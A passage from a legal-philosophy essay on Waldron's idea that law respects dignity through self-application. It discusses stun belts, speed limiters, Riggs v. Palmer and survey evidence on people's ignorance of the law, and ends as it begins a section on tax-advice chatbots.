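This suggests a better test than whether the person still has a choice. A threat leaves room for self-application only if the person can keep thinking about the norm. A driver who knows she may be fined for speeding can still attend to the road. Mar had to answer hostile questions while wondering what might count as an outburst, and an officer who thought he had committed one could have shocked him without a hearing. Good behaviour could not fully protect him either, since the court found that belts had gone off by accident in a troubling number of cases.

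The court also said that the judge could not impose the belt on Mar because it was in his best interests, even if it was. The opinion cites a rule that judges may not force a lawyer on a competent defendant who wants to represent himself. The same objection applies to anyone who overrides a competent person's handling of her own case for her own good, even without a stun belt.

But the court did not ban the belt. It accepted that Mar's history might well have justified restraints if the record had established it and the judge had relied on it. According to the lower court, that history included an escape and threats against guards. In this case, respect for dignity put a burden of proof on officials, which they could have met.

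### A promise that officials break

Waldron lists stun belts among American failures. He also mentions prisons so frightening that prosecutors use defendants' dread of them in plea bargaining, and reports of guards "herding" prisoners with cattle prods. Officials in a working legal system have thus reportedly used cattle prods on people, though Waldron uses the cattle prod to illustrate what law is not.

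Waldron compares such failures to a broken promise. A legal system makes some commitments explicitly, when a legislature or court publishes a norm, and the norm belongs to the system even when officials ignore it. Other commitments are implicit in procedures and traditions, which Waldron says can "convey a sort of promise". He thinks it fatuous to conclude from the failures that the commitment never existed.

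A critic could object that nothing would now count against the account. On this account, a judge who listens patiently to a defendant shows law's respect for dignity, and guards who strap a stun belt on him betray that respect.

The complaint fails for explicit commitments. California's courts had restricted restraints since 1871, the trial judge did not follow the rule, and so Mar got a new trial. Anyone can look up such a rule and check whether officials who break it make excuses or lose on appeal. But a dissent in the California Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *People v. Jackson* protested that a man had stood trial and received a death sentence while wearing a stun belt "without lawful justification". If courts regularly excused this, the rule in *Mar* would begin to look like a promise that nobody meant. Some legal promises also have explicit exceptions. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished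 slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime". Waldron treats this exception as a vestige of the old denial of dignity, which it is, but guards who rely on it are not breaking a promise, because the drafters wrote the exception into the amendment.

Implicit commitments are more of a problem, because a person who makes a promise normally says something at a particular moment. When the only evidence of a commitment is a set of practices, the bad practices have to count as evidence along with the good ones. If prosecutors exploit the terror of prison for decades, and judges know this and accept the resulting guilty pleas, then it is at least as accurate to say that the system governs partly by terror as to say that it promises not to.

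Waldron's definition of law, on the other hand, can't be refuted by counterexamples. He could answer that the slave and apartheid systems discussed in *Human Dignity and the Rule of Law* (Riley, 2015) fall short of the modern idea of law. But then no system that withheld the promise could count against the claim that law makes it, and the definition can't settle whether the courts of Kern County respect the people who appear in them.

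### Speed limiters in Europe and America

A speed limiter involves far less violence than a stun belt, but it can take away more choice. The version in European cars takes away very little. According to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, ISA was to become mandatory for new models from July 2022 and for every new car sold from July 2024. The car gets the speed limit from road signs, roadside signals or a digital map, and alerts the driver when she exceeds it, for example through the accelerator pedal.

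Article 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) protects the driver's choice. She must be able to switch speed assistance off, although it comes back on the next time she starts the car. Even while it is on, it must not affect her ability to drive faster than the speed it prompts. The regulation describes speed assistance as help in keeping to the "appropriate speed for the road environment", but the feedback depends on the speed limit, not the weather, so a driver in fog still has to work out for herself what speed is reasonable.

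American lawmakers have gone further for a small group of drivers. Washington, D.C., started the first programme in October 2025, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices*. Virginia became the first state to follow on 1 July 2026. Judges there may order people convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding to install a device that uses GPS to hold the car to the posted limit (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*).

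Washington State's law takes effect in January 2029 and, according to the trucking magazine Land Line, will let drivers override the device three times a month. Illinois adopted a law in June 2026 that makes a limiter mandatory after two offences in a year, Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. The Governors Highway Safety Association also counts Maryland among the states with similar legislation. By November, Hurd (2026) was treating these laws as a national trend in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*.

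Emily Gallagher, who sponsored a speed limiter bill in New York, told Governing that the aim was more to change drivers' behaviour than to punish them. Mari Leavitt, the sponsor in Washington State, told Fortune that if people choose to drive very fast with a limiter, "they can't". Leavitt's description is more accurate. Unlike a fine, a limiter slows a driver down without giving her a reason to slow down. She may not have changed her mind about speeding, and she may drive as she did before when the device comes off.

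### Making the offence impossible

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this way of governing "technological management." The authorities design a place or a product so that people cannot do the unwanted thing, instead of passing a law against it. For example, they might block a street with steel bollards rather than put up a "no entry" sign. To obey the sign, a driver has to understand it, see that it applies to her, and turn the wheel. The bollards will stop her even if she doesn't notice them.

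In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword connects this with dignity differently from Waldron. He argues that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do what they judge to be right. Regulators should therefore protect the conditions that any community of moral agents needs for staying alive, for acting on plans, and for learning and practising moral judgment. If engineers prevent every wrong, people lose occasions to learn and practise moral judgment. For example, a driver who slows down near a school because children live there deserves credit that a driver whose car slows itself does not, even though both travel at the same speed.

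Brownsword worries about a culture of reliance on smart machines. He does not claim that one set of bollards would stunt anyone's moral development, and it is unlikely to. He recommends monitoring and public debate about the terms on which communities accept these machines, not a ban. The weakness of his argument is that he does not indicate how many opportunities to do wrong a person needs, and most people already have plenty at home.

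Waldron's account identifies a loss that does not depend on the total. "Perfect enforcement" of a speed limit can mean that cameras detect every breach and every offender is fined, or that limiters prevent every breach. If cameras detect every breach, a driver still applies the norm to herself, and she can break it for a good reason and argue her case afterwards. If limiters prevent every breach, she no longer applies the norm to herself, and because she is never charged, she gets no hearing at which to say that the map was out of date or that her passenger was bleeding. A wrong map is a realistic possibility, since the European regulation itself calls for performance targets that "avoid or minimise the error rate".

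In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) give reasons to welcome machines in this area. They start from Philip Pettit's idea that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with her choices at will, even if that person is kind and never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a gentle master. Police officers and other officials have some of this power whenever the law leaves them discretion. An automated system has no will of its own, so replacing an official with one makes people freer, provided that elected representatives set it up for reasons everyone can accept and people can contest its results.

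Nobody used the stun belt to shock Mar, but for the rest of the trial he was at the mercy of whoever held the transmitter. A speed limiter treats a driver the same way whatever an officer thinks of her face or her car. Judged by how much each device subjects a person to someone else's discretion, the limiter is much better, even though it makes speeding impossible while the belt left Mar able to misbehave.

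The discretion that Sparks and Jayaram want to remove belongs to officials. A red-light camera replaces the officer at the junction but leaves the driver to stop, while a fixed speed limiter replaces the driver's decision as well. The limiter does spare drivers some roadside arguments with the police about speeding. That benefit is no reason to prefer it to a camera, which can record a driver's speed without an officer's discretion and still leaves her in control of it.

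### A speed limit for one person

A computer could also change the norm itself. Instead of applying one speed limit to everyone, it might use data about a driver's habits, reactions and present condition to set a limit for her alone, on that road and that night. The legal scholars Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, call such orders "computationally personalised norms" and imagine people receiving them through a "legal satnav" on a phone. They also use the phrase "technological management", but they mean the detailed direction of particular people's affairs, whether or not those people can disobey.

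Endicott and Yeung see advantages in measuring how well each person is actually driving. A fixed blood-alcohol limit is easy for the police to apply, but it lets some people drive when they are badly impaired and stops others who would have been safe. A ban on driving when "unduly dangerous" would match the law's purpose exactly, but it would leave drivers subject to the judgment of whichever officer stopped them. A system that measured each person's driving might avoid both problems, and Endicott and Yeung have no objection in principle to using one.

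Endicott and Yeung object to Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz's suggestion that when someone dies without a will, a computer could infer from her data who she would have wanted to inherit. They ask why, if the inferences are so good, anyone should bother to make a will. The computer could also send her uncle a present, or register her as married to a suitable man. Her preferences might be better satisfied than if she had acted herself, but she would not have given or promised anybody anything, and her uncle would have no reason to thank her.

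Endicott and Yeung draw from such cases a principle of private agency, which requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves "in certain crucial respects". A parallel principle of public agency requires officials and institutions to act for reasons they can be held to. Suppose a computer could predict almost perfectly whether a tribunal would classify an Uber driver as an employee. Endicott and Yeung would let a lawyer use the prediction to advise a client, but they would not give it the force of a judgment, because no one would have considered the driver's case and decided it. They would also let a computer draft a will, as long as the person can sign it, change it or throw it away.

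A speed limiter would probably pass this test, since Endicott and Yeung say that nobody is entitled to drive merely because she decides to, whereas she is entitled to vote or marry on that basis. They seem right that driving matters less than voting or marrying, but their distinction fits less well with Waldron, whose evidence that law shows respect consists largely of minor matters such as tax returns and driving in fog. Endicott and Yeung admit that they have no complete list of the crucial respects. If the list covers only momentous acts, a state could honour it and still automate most of what Waldron calls self-application.

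The satnav and the limiter also damage different parts of self-application. A driver whose satnav gives her a personal limit of 43 mph can still exceed it, but she has no public norm to check the number against and no neighbour with the same limit to discuss it with. If a limiter instead holds her to the posted 70, she understands the norm but can't break it.

### What each device leaves to the driver

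For a posted speed limit, the devices can be put in order by how much self-application they leave.

1. A warning leaves all of it. It may even improve matters, because a driver who missed the sign now knows which norm to apply.
2. A limit that she can override at any time reverses the effort involved. She has to do something to break the limit, where before she had to do something to keep it. The decision is still hers, though on a long drive she may stop making it.
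3. A limit with three overrides a month, as in Washington State's law, makes her decide which occasions are worth one. After the third, she has no decision left to make about the limit until the next month.
4. A fixed limit leaves her no decision about the maximum. Below it she still has to judge what is reasonable, because a device that holds a car to 70 mph will let it do 70 in thick fog.

The last point considerably reduces the loss of dignity, because a fixed limiter enforces only the rule. The driver arguably loses the dignity of obeying that rule but still has the dignity of judging what the standard requires.

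Even this reduced loss has to be weighed against the deaths that fast drivers cause. The people they kill have the same high rank as the drivers, and death ends their ability to apply norms to themselves. BGR reports that the European Transport Safety Council expects speed assistance to cut road deaths in the EU by 20%. Waldron doesn't say how to weigh lives against drivers' self-command, but if the true figure is anywhere near that, it is hard to believe that any plausible weighing would favour the drivers.

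However, the 20% figure is a forecast for a system that drivers can override. It directly supports the European design, but the case for a fixed limit on everyone depends on how many *additional* lives that limit would save, which the forecast does not include. That number might be large, since the most dangerous drivers are presumably the most likely to switch the system off.

The case for limiters is much stronger for those drivers. IIHS's *Washington state* (2026), a case study from an American road-safety institute, describes the state's law as meant for people whom repeated enforcement has not reliably changed. They have had the chance to apply the limit to themselves, and the state has a record that they failed to do so. The usual alternative is to suspend their licences, which formally takes away more freedom but often doesn't stop them driving. Leavitt cites studies in which about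 three-quarters of people who lose their licences drive anyway. In Virginia, a judge decides case by case after a conviction, which comes close to the "manifest need" that California requires for a stun belt. The limiter also has a better purpose than Mar's judge had, because it protects other people as well as protecting the driver from herself.

A fixed limiter stops a driver from speeding even on the rare occasion when speeding is the right thing to do, such as when carrying a badly injured passenger on an empty road at three in the morning. An override lets the driver decide when to break the limit and answer for it later. Engineers could instead build a limiter that recognised emergencies and lifted the limit automatically. This would be safer than a free override and less rigid than a fixed limit, but someone other than the driver would have decided what the speed limit was for.

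## Riggs v. Palmer: who decides what the spirit of the law requires

A driver who decides that an emergency justifies speeding has to judge what the speed limit is for, and so does an engineer who builds that exception into a speed limiter. Lawyers disagree about who may act on such a judgment when it conflicts with the wording of the law. American law schools usually introduce the problem with Riggs v. Palmer, a case about a poisoning on a farm in northern New York.

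Francis Palmer, a widower in his sixties, made a will in August 1880. According to the opening of the court's opinion, reproduced in City Tech OpenLab's *Riggs v. Palmer* (2024), he left small legacies to his daughters, Mrs. Riggs and Mrs. Preston, and almost everything else to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. Palmer remarried in March 1882, and he had shown some intention of revoking the gifts to Elmer. In April he drank rum laced with strychnine and died. Elmer, who was sixteen, knew what the will gave him. The court wrote that he killed his grandfather to stop him from changing the will and to get the property at once.

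A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder. The usual sentence was life in prison, but the judge sent him to New York's new reformatory at Elmira, which paroled him in 1886 (Meyer 2024, *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*). His aunts sued to keep him from taking the farm.

The aunts' difficulty was that the will was valid and no New York statute barred murderers from inheriting. A court-appointed referee ruled for Elmer, and so did three judges on the first appeal, *Preston v. Palmer* (1887). Landon, writing for the judges, observed that the civil codes of France and Lower Canada disqualified killers and that New York had evidently omitted to do the same. The aunts relied on a recent US Supreme Court decision that a murderer could not collect on his victim's life insurance. Landon replied that insurance is a contract, and no insurer agrees to pay the person who kills the insured. A will,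 by contrast, is one person's choice of heirs in a form the legislature has prescribed. Landon wrote that the legislature might now want to disqualify murderers, but "we cannot declare it".

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided Riggs v. Palmer in October 1889. The vote was five to two, although the draft of Waldron's lecture on the case gives it as three to two.

### Earl's two arguments and Gray's answer

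Judge Robert Earl conceded for the majority that the statutes on wills, "if literally construed", gave the farm to the murderer. He made two separate arguments for departing from the literal reading, in an opinion that the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* quotes at length.

Earl argued from the purpose of the statutes themselves. He reasoned that the legislature passed them so that people could leave property to those they wanted to benefit, and that it could never have intended to benefit someone who killed the testator to make the will take effect. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so Earl borrowed a test from Matthew Bacon's Abridgment, an old digest of English law. The judge imagines asking the lawmaker whether he meant to include this case, and gives the answer that an upright and reasonable man would have given.

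His other argument, which did not depend on what the legislature intended, was that all laws are subject to certain fundamental maxims of the common law. These include the rules that nobody may profit by his own fraud, take advantage of his own wrong, or "acquire property by his own crime". The maxims could defeat a valid will without the support of a statute.

Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. He said he would have liked to agree with the majority, but denied that the question lay "within the domain of conscience". He argued that the legislature had specified exactly how people could make, alter and revoke wills, and had left the courts no room to add to the list. He also thought that the majority was punishing Elmer a second time, after the criminal courts had fixed his sentence. He complained that the court was making a new will for Francis Palmer, who might not have wanted his daughters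 to have the farm.

Gray's last point is about self-application, though he would not have used that term. Francis had used the statute as its drafters intended. He had learned the formalities, followed them, and decided who would get his land. A court that changes the result afterwards overrides his decision as well as Elmer's claim. But Elmer had already overridden Francis's choices in a worse way by killing him, which ended his power to change his mind, so respect for those choices supports the dissent less than Gray supposed.

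### Principles from a rubbish heap

Waldron devoted the first of his 2025 Quain Lectures to the case. In *Back to Principles*, Waldron (2025) argues that *Riggs* would have been easy without the principle against profiting from wrongdoing, because a competent man had made a proper will and the criminal law had dealt with his killer. The principle made the case hard, and the majority then resolved it by giving that principle more weight than the authority of the statute.

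The lecture takes its idea of a legal principle from Ronald Dworkin, the philosopher who made *Riggs* famous outside the law of wills. A rule such as a 55 mph limit either applies or does not, whereas a principle counts in favour of a result and a judge has to balance it against other principles. No legislature enacts a principle, and it has no canonical formulation, meaning no official wording that everyone must start from.

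The maxim has no official wording, so it is unclear how far it reaches. Earl's own sentence lists fraud, wrong, iniquity and crime, which cover different people. If the maxim applies to every wrong, it covers a South African husband who slept with a loaded revolver under his pillow and killed his wife when it went off one night. A court there barred him from inheriting under her will but let him keep his half of their joint property. Another South African court allowed a son to inherit from the father he had shot while mentally disturbed. Waldron asks whether a woman who kills a violent husband and is convicted of a lesser form of homicide should lose her own share of the couple's property as well as whatever he left her. New York's courts were still working out how widely the maxim applied more than a century after *Riggs*. The New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible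 for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) summarises a decision that stopped a man from receiving his mother-in-law's estate through his wife, who had since died.

The driver in the fog had an easier task because she and the police officer were both applying the same word, "reasonable", even if they might disagree about what it meant there.

A lawyer trying to determine the content of a principle might look for one that fits the existing law as a whole. Waldron compares that body of law to a midden, the heap of household rubbish that archaeologists dig through. Its contributors include liberals from last year, conservatives from a century ago, religious campaigners from the 1870s and feminists from the 1970s. Some of the material is rotten, and in the *Dred Scott* case of 1857 Chief Justice Taney found ample support in American law for the principle that Black Americans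 could not be citizens. Waldron thinks lawyers cannot dismiss such a principle merely because it is repugnant, since a principle drawn from law that their opponents helped to make will sometimes be their opponents' principle.

Dworkin tended to imagine a single ideal judge, whom he called Hercules, building the most coherent account of the law he could. Waldron replies that there are always two attorneys, each searching the law for material that helps a client, and that one attorney's impressive argument from principle does not show that the other cannot build one too. Gray could also appeal to principles, including the authority of elected lawmakers, people's need to rely on published law, and the idea that punishments must be specified in advance. Waldron thinks these can be made to look as compelling as Earl's maxim.

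He also offers what he calls an unkind definition of a legal principle: a solemn-sounding proposition that a jurist makes up to reach a result the ordinary sources of law would not allow. Meyer thinks this is more or less what happened in *Riggs*. On his account, the judges could not bear to see Elmer go free after four years and enjoy the farm as well, so they chose principles to fit the outcome and then dropped them. For thirty years most American state courts refused to follow the decision. In 1896 the Court of Appeals itself found a less drastic solution in its equity powers. These allow a court to leave legal title where the statute puts it and still forbid the holder to enjoy the property.

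Meyer offers this as a hypothesis, and judges can be outraged by a result and also sincerely believe that the law forbids it. Earl did not invent his claim that civilised countries shared the maxim, since Landon had listed several of them while ruling the other way. Waldron's general argument also has a gap, because two lawyers can each build a case without the two cases being equally good. He says only that nothing guarantees that the law favours one of them, and it may well do so when someone murders for an inheritance. The Historical Society of the New York Courts now calls the rule in *Riggs* a bedrock principle of the state's law. Waldron's doubts have more force in the case of the woman who killed a violent husband, where lawyers who all accept the maxim still disagree about what it forbids.

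### What legislators share

Earl's argument from purpose has a different weakness. Bacon's test requires the judge to question one imaginary lawmaker, but a legislature has many members, who usually disagree with each other.

In *Legislators' Intentions and Unintentional Legislation* (1995), Waldron argued against treating an assembly as though it had a mind, and he developed the argument in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Members of a modern legislature represent groups with opposed interests and beliefs. They vote for the same bill for different reasons, and some vote for it only because a compromise improved it slightly. They do share the text that they debated, amended and passed. Waldron therefore rejects appeals to a legislature's collective intention beyond the words of the text.

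A statute can end up matching nobody's aims. Suppose three legislators vote separately on three clauses of a bill on wills. The clauses require two witnesses, let parents disinherit their children, and allow only a later written will to revoke an earlier one. Anna supports the clauses on witnesses and disinheritance, Ben supports those on disinheritance and revocation, and Carla supports those on witnesses and revocation. Each clause passes by two votes to one. All three then vote for the finished bill because they think it better than having no law. The statute contains a combination that none of them wanted, so a judge who asks what the legislature was trying to achieve will find three different aims, none of which fits the whole statute.

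Waldron wants judges to keep to the text partly out of respect for people who disagree about justice. They still need common laws, and voting on a text lets them have some without pretending to agree. If a judge later replaces the words with one faction's aims, she takes away whatever the other side won in the bargaining.

This argument is weaker in *Riggs* than it would be for a tax or labour law, because it is hard to imagine any legislator in Albany defending a murderer's right to inherit from his victim. But legislators might have disagreed about who should get the farm instead, or whether the bar on inheriting should cover manslaughter. The judge would have to put those questions to Bacon's imaginary lawmaker too, and the answers might just be her own views.

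A critic could say that Waldron's view makes lawmaking absurd. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* compares a legislature without intentions to a shaman throwing bones, except that the shaman can at least interpret the result. It argues that what a law requires would then have no connection to the body that passed it. Waldron can answer that legislators know roughly how readers will understand the words they vote for, and that this connection is enough.

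But readers do need some idea of purpose to understand those words. An American statute requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks this permanently satisfies the condition. Readers understand that the declaration must concern the present hostilities, without asking what any senator privately hoped for. Waldron's argument is compatible with using purpose in this modest way, where readers find it in the text and its setting. It is an argument against judges using a grander purpose to override what the text plainly provides.

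### Waldron's other view of the spirit

In the Tanner Lectures, Waldron counts arguing from the spirit of the law among the ways law respects people, so none of this makes him a defender of the bare letter. He adds in a note that these are arguments about what the law *is*, not requests for a better law. One party says that a proposition cannot be inferred from the law as it stands, and the other replies that it can, if we credit the law with more coherence than people have before. The aunts' case fits this description closely.

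The lectures of 2009 and 2025 are hard to reconcile. The earlier ones assume that the law has a rationale people can grasp, but if the law is really a midden, it may have no single rationale. The dignity of arguing about the law's spirit would then have to come less from discovering that spirit than from having a tribunal take one's own account of it seriously. This is a lesser form of dignity, but still a real one, because a court that listens may be persuaded.

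There is a similar tension in Hart and Sacks's book, from which Waldron took the idea of self-application. Meyer notes that the book also holds up *Riggs* as an exemplary decision. Under Hart and Sacks's purposive method of interpretation, a court should decide what purpose to attribute to a statute, then read the words to carry out that purpose as well as possible, without giving them a meaning they will not bear. Unless the contrary was unmistakable, the court should presume that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". This partly avoids Waldron's objection, since a judge can attribute a purpose to a divided assembly without claiming that its members actually had that purpose in mind. But the judge must then decide what a reasonable legislature would have wanted, and the legislators may have been divided on that question.

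The case poses a problem for self-application. A neighbour who wanted to buy the farm from Elmer before the aunts sued could have read the will and the statute, found nothing in either that barred a murderer from inheriting, and concluded that the farm was Elmer's to sell. To see the risk, he would have had to guess that a court would put a purpose or a maxim ahead of the words he had read.

Hart and Sacks could reply that the neighbour, too, should have read the statute purposively. This reply has some force, since a person who works out what "reasonable speed" requires is already thinking about purposes. But people particularly need certainty about wills and land titles. Rudy Stanko and the patrolman who followed him could not agree on the purpose of a speed law as applied to eight miles of Montana road, and strangers will not always agree on the purpose of inheritance law either.

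Waldron admits in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* that letting people argue about the law respects their dignity but makes the law less certain, so they can be less confident in applying it to themselves. He thinks this tension is largely unavoidable and that the rule of law points "in both directions". He adds that people can interpret a whole array of norms and precedents, and need not apply one rule at a time. This helps someone with a lawyer and plenty of time more than it helps the neighbour.

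### A tribunal that must answer

When people disagree about what a law requires, Waldron thinks they should get a hearing. He complains that legal philosophers have said surprisingly little about hearings. Fuller's eight principles, for example, hardly cover what happens in a courtroom. Waldron adds ten procedural requirements that government must meet before it imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone. They include an impartial tribunal, an independent judge with legal training, a lawyer and time to prepare, the chance to confront witnesses and present evidence, and some right of appeal. The two that matter especially in *Riggs* are that each party must be able to argue about what the legal norms mean, and that the tribunal must give reasons that respond to the arguments.

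Much of this happened in the dispute over the farm. The aunts lost twice and were able to appeal. Elmer eventually lost the farm, but the court treated him as someone with a case to make. Although a jury had found him guilty of murder, his lawyers argued before the state's highest court that the property was legally his. The judges had to give reasons, not just express disgust. Earl answered the complaint that they were adding to Elmer's punishment by saying that the decision took nothing he owned and only stopped him from acquiring something by his crime. Gray explained to the aunts why an argument he found morally attractive did not persuade him.

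Meyer's history complicates this account. The majority opinion never mentions the reformatory or the early release. If the judges ruled against Elmer because his sentence was light, his lawyers had no proper opportunity to answer the real reason for the decision. They might have argued, for instance, that New York had created the reformatory precisely so that some offenders could start again. Gray seems to have noticed something of the kind, because he warned his colleagues that they could not call the punishment insufficient. A duty to give reasons protects the parties much less if judges may keep their actual reasons to themselves.

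The requirement to answer the parties also bears on whether computers should decide cases. Waldron criticises H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz for describing courts only by their output, as bodies with power to settle whether someone has broken a rule. A secret tribunal that never heard the parties would fit that description, as would a machine that read a file and printed the correct result.

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a related point in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He argues that discussion of AI judges concentrates on whether their decisions would be correct and neglects the value of a process in which someone explains a decision, answers for it, and has a reciprocal relation with the person it affects. He does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge. Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking in 2023 as the head of civil justice in England and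 Wales, gave a more practical reason for limits. He was willing to let machines make some decisions, subject to appeal to a human judge, but he doubted that people would ever accept a machine's ruling on something as personal as the welfare of a child.

Public acceptance may change, so Vos's reason could weaken over time. Waldron's requirements do not clearly exclude a machine either. Current AI systems can process each side's submissions and reply to every point, which some human judges fail to do. The better argument for a human judge is that a human is answerable for the decision. Earl had to put his name to his reasons, his colleagues could publicly dissent from them, and he would live under the rule he had announced.

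### Does anyone have an interest in getting the spirit wrong?

One objection to the emphasis on hearings is that if the spirit is part of the law, the law never entitled Elmer to the farm, so he lost nothing of his own when the court ruled against him. On this view, nobody's dignity depends on being allowed to misapply the law. A person who insists on the letter of a law against its true purpose is mistaken, and anyone who prevents the mistake, whether a judge, a lawyer or an adviser, does not wrong her.

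This is partly right. Waldron values people's ability to apply the norms that bind them, which is different from the freedom to make norms up. Elmer had no right to win, and if every competent reader had agreed that the maxim barred him, it would be hard to say that losing without an argument harmed him much.

But competent readers did not agree. Six of the legal officials who ruled on Elmer's claim, including the referee, thought the farm was his, and five thought it was not. The five heard lawyers for both sides and prevailed because they sat on the court with the final say. To say that Elmer was mistaken about the spirit of the law takes their conclusion for granted and treats the proceedings that led to it as mere delay. Criminal trials show why this is wrong. Even a guilty defendant has a right to a trial, and a sheriff who locks him up without one wrongs him.

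If the executor of Francis Palmer's will had quietly given the farm to the aunts because he was sure the law could not be meant to reward a murderer, the land would have ended up with the same people. But Elmer would have received the executor's opinion instead of a court's judgment, and the executor had no duty to hear him and no authority to settle the question. An executor who doubted Elmer's right to inherit could have asked a court to decide.

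The wrong would have been worse if Elmer's own lawyer had reached the same conclusion and left out the argument from the statute's wording without telling him. The lawyer was free to tell Elmer that he deserved to lose, and perhaps to refuse the case. But if he took the case and left out the argument, he would have been deciding against his client a question that was for the court to decide. He could hardly have said the argument was not worth making, since it had persuaded a referee, three judges and two dissenters.

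## Tax assistants and chatbots that tell people what the law says

Unlike Elmer Palmer, who had lawyers to argue his reading of the law, most people work out their legal position without a lawyer, and surveys show that they often get it wrong. This is a serious problem for Waldron, since people can hardly apply norms to their own conduct if they don't know what the norms are.

For example, an employer in any American state except Montana can normally fire an employee for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, unless a contract or a particular law, such as the ban on racial discrimination, forbids it. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended this arrangement, known as employment at will, partly by arguing that workers understand it. Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, tested that claim by giving more than 330 unemployed workers in the St. Louis area short descriptions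 of dismissals and asking which were lawful. Of these workers, 89% wrongly thought the law forbade firing someone out of personal dislike. Fewer than one in ten correctly answered more than half of six key questions about the at-will rule. Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, found very similar answers in New York and California.

The rule these workers misunderstood gives a power to employers, so their ignorance had not led them to break any law. But an employee who thinks the law already protects her job has no reason to bargain for a contract that does.

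Mistakes about criminal law can have worse consequences. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, chose four states that each had an unusual criminal law and gave 203 state university employees four stories. In one, Albert is late for a film and runs past a mugging victim with a serious head wound. She asks him to call for help, but he doesn't, although he passes several public telephones. Wisconsin required bystanders to help in such cases and the other three states did not. The respondents said what punishment they thought Albert deserved, if any, and then what they thought their own state would impose.

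| Conduct in the story | Which of the four states made it a crime | Expected punishment, in states where it was a crime | Expected punishment, in states where it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to help an injured stranger | Wisconsin | 36% | 39% |
| Failing to report a known felon | South Dakota | 80% | 76% |
| Killing an attacker instead of safely retreating | North Dakota and Wisconsin | 79% | 71% |
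| Killing a fleeing burglar to recover property | All except Texas | 77% | 49% |

If everyone had known the law, the third column would be 100% in every row and the last column 0%. In the first three stories, the law made almost no difference to what people believed. The respondents had lived in their states for 28 years on average, and those who had lived there longest did no better. The best predictor of what a person thought the state would do was what she thought it should do. Texans were less likely than the others to expect punishment for shooting the burglar, which is consistent with their law, but about half of them still expected it. Darley and his colleagues suspect that the Texas legislature had enacted an attitude Texans already held.

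The study is limited because only 29% of the people invited took part and the researchers deliberately picked laws that most states lack. But university employees are better educated than most people, so a broader sample might have done worse. The researchers also searched newspapers from the state capitals and found no coverage of the new duties or of trials for breaking them. A Wisconsin resident who thought that Albert would go free was wrong about the statute, but may have correctly predicted that prosecutors would not charge him.

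Benjamin van Rooij's review of the research, *Do People Know the Law?* (2021), reports that ignorance and misunderstanding of the law are common in employment, family life, criminal justice, education and health care. It also finds evidence that people equate their own norms with the law. How much people know varies by topic. *Legal Needs Legal Capability and the Role of PLE* (2017), Law for Life's summary of British findings, reports that an average of 59% of people showed some understanding of their rights when tested on realistic situations, but 37% did for divorce or separation.

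### Complying by conscience

Suppose a woman in Wisconsin finds the mugging victim and phones for an ambulance. She has done what the statute requires, and would have done the same without it. But she hasn't applied it to herself, because she has never heard of it.

A contributor to Jotwell considers whether this matters, suggesting that people may not need to know the law as long as it matches their intuitions about what it is. A society could be orderly on that basis, but it would not be the one Waldron describes, because officials would be relying on the woman's upbringing rather than on her ability to understand and follow a published norm.

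Waldron's account is more convincing where the law uses standards. Consulting one's conscience is a large part of applying a standard like "reasonable speed". A driver who has never read the traffic code but slows down in fog out of concern for other people is making the judgment that the legislature left to her.

Conscience is no help with many rules, such as how large a person's medical bills must be before she can deduct them from her taxable income. But most people know they don't know such things, and they read the instructions. A survey that asks people about the law without warning will underestimate how well they do with the form in front of them. The survey evidence is most damaging for rules that people wrongly believe they know, because people don't look up a law they think they already know.

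It also reflects badly on officials. If law respects people by addressing their understanding, then officials who enact a surprising duty and make no effort to tell anyone about it show people little respect. Wisconsin published its statute, which formally satisfies Fuller's demand for publicity, but most of the Wisconsin residents in the study evidently did not know about the duty.

### Help for people without a lawyer

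An intermediary that explained the law could therefore increase self-application. Waldron accepts that laws may have to reach people through specialists, but specialists are expensive. Lauritsen and Steenhuis (2019), in *Substantive Legal Software Quality*, describe a vast unmet need for decent, affordable legal help. Swider, in a conference paper on tax advice, argues that language models could help people who prepare their own returns. Ordinary tax software gets simple returns right, but people with complicated affairs may not understand the merits of the different positions open to them. An adviser who explained those positions would enable them to exercise their own judgment in choosing one.

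Human help is not always good either. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, cites a study of 1999 tax returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, adjusted the credit on 51% of self-prepared returns, 45% of returns prepared by accountants and attorneys, and 72% of returns prepared by enrolled agents, who are licensed tax specialists. These figures suggest that paying for help doesn't guarantee getting the law right. They don't prove that the specialists made things worse, because people with difficult returns may be more likely to pay for help.

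Free official help has also become scarcer. Cauble reports that by May 2025 the IRS had lost between 17% and 19% of its staff in various tax-filing programmes, and that cuts had closed more than 110 of its walk-in centres. Many people who turn to a chatbot would otherwise have had to guess or wait in a telephone queue. Chatbots should be judged against those alternatives, and even an imperfect one can do a lot of good by comparison.

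### The Interactive Tax Assistant

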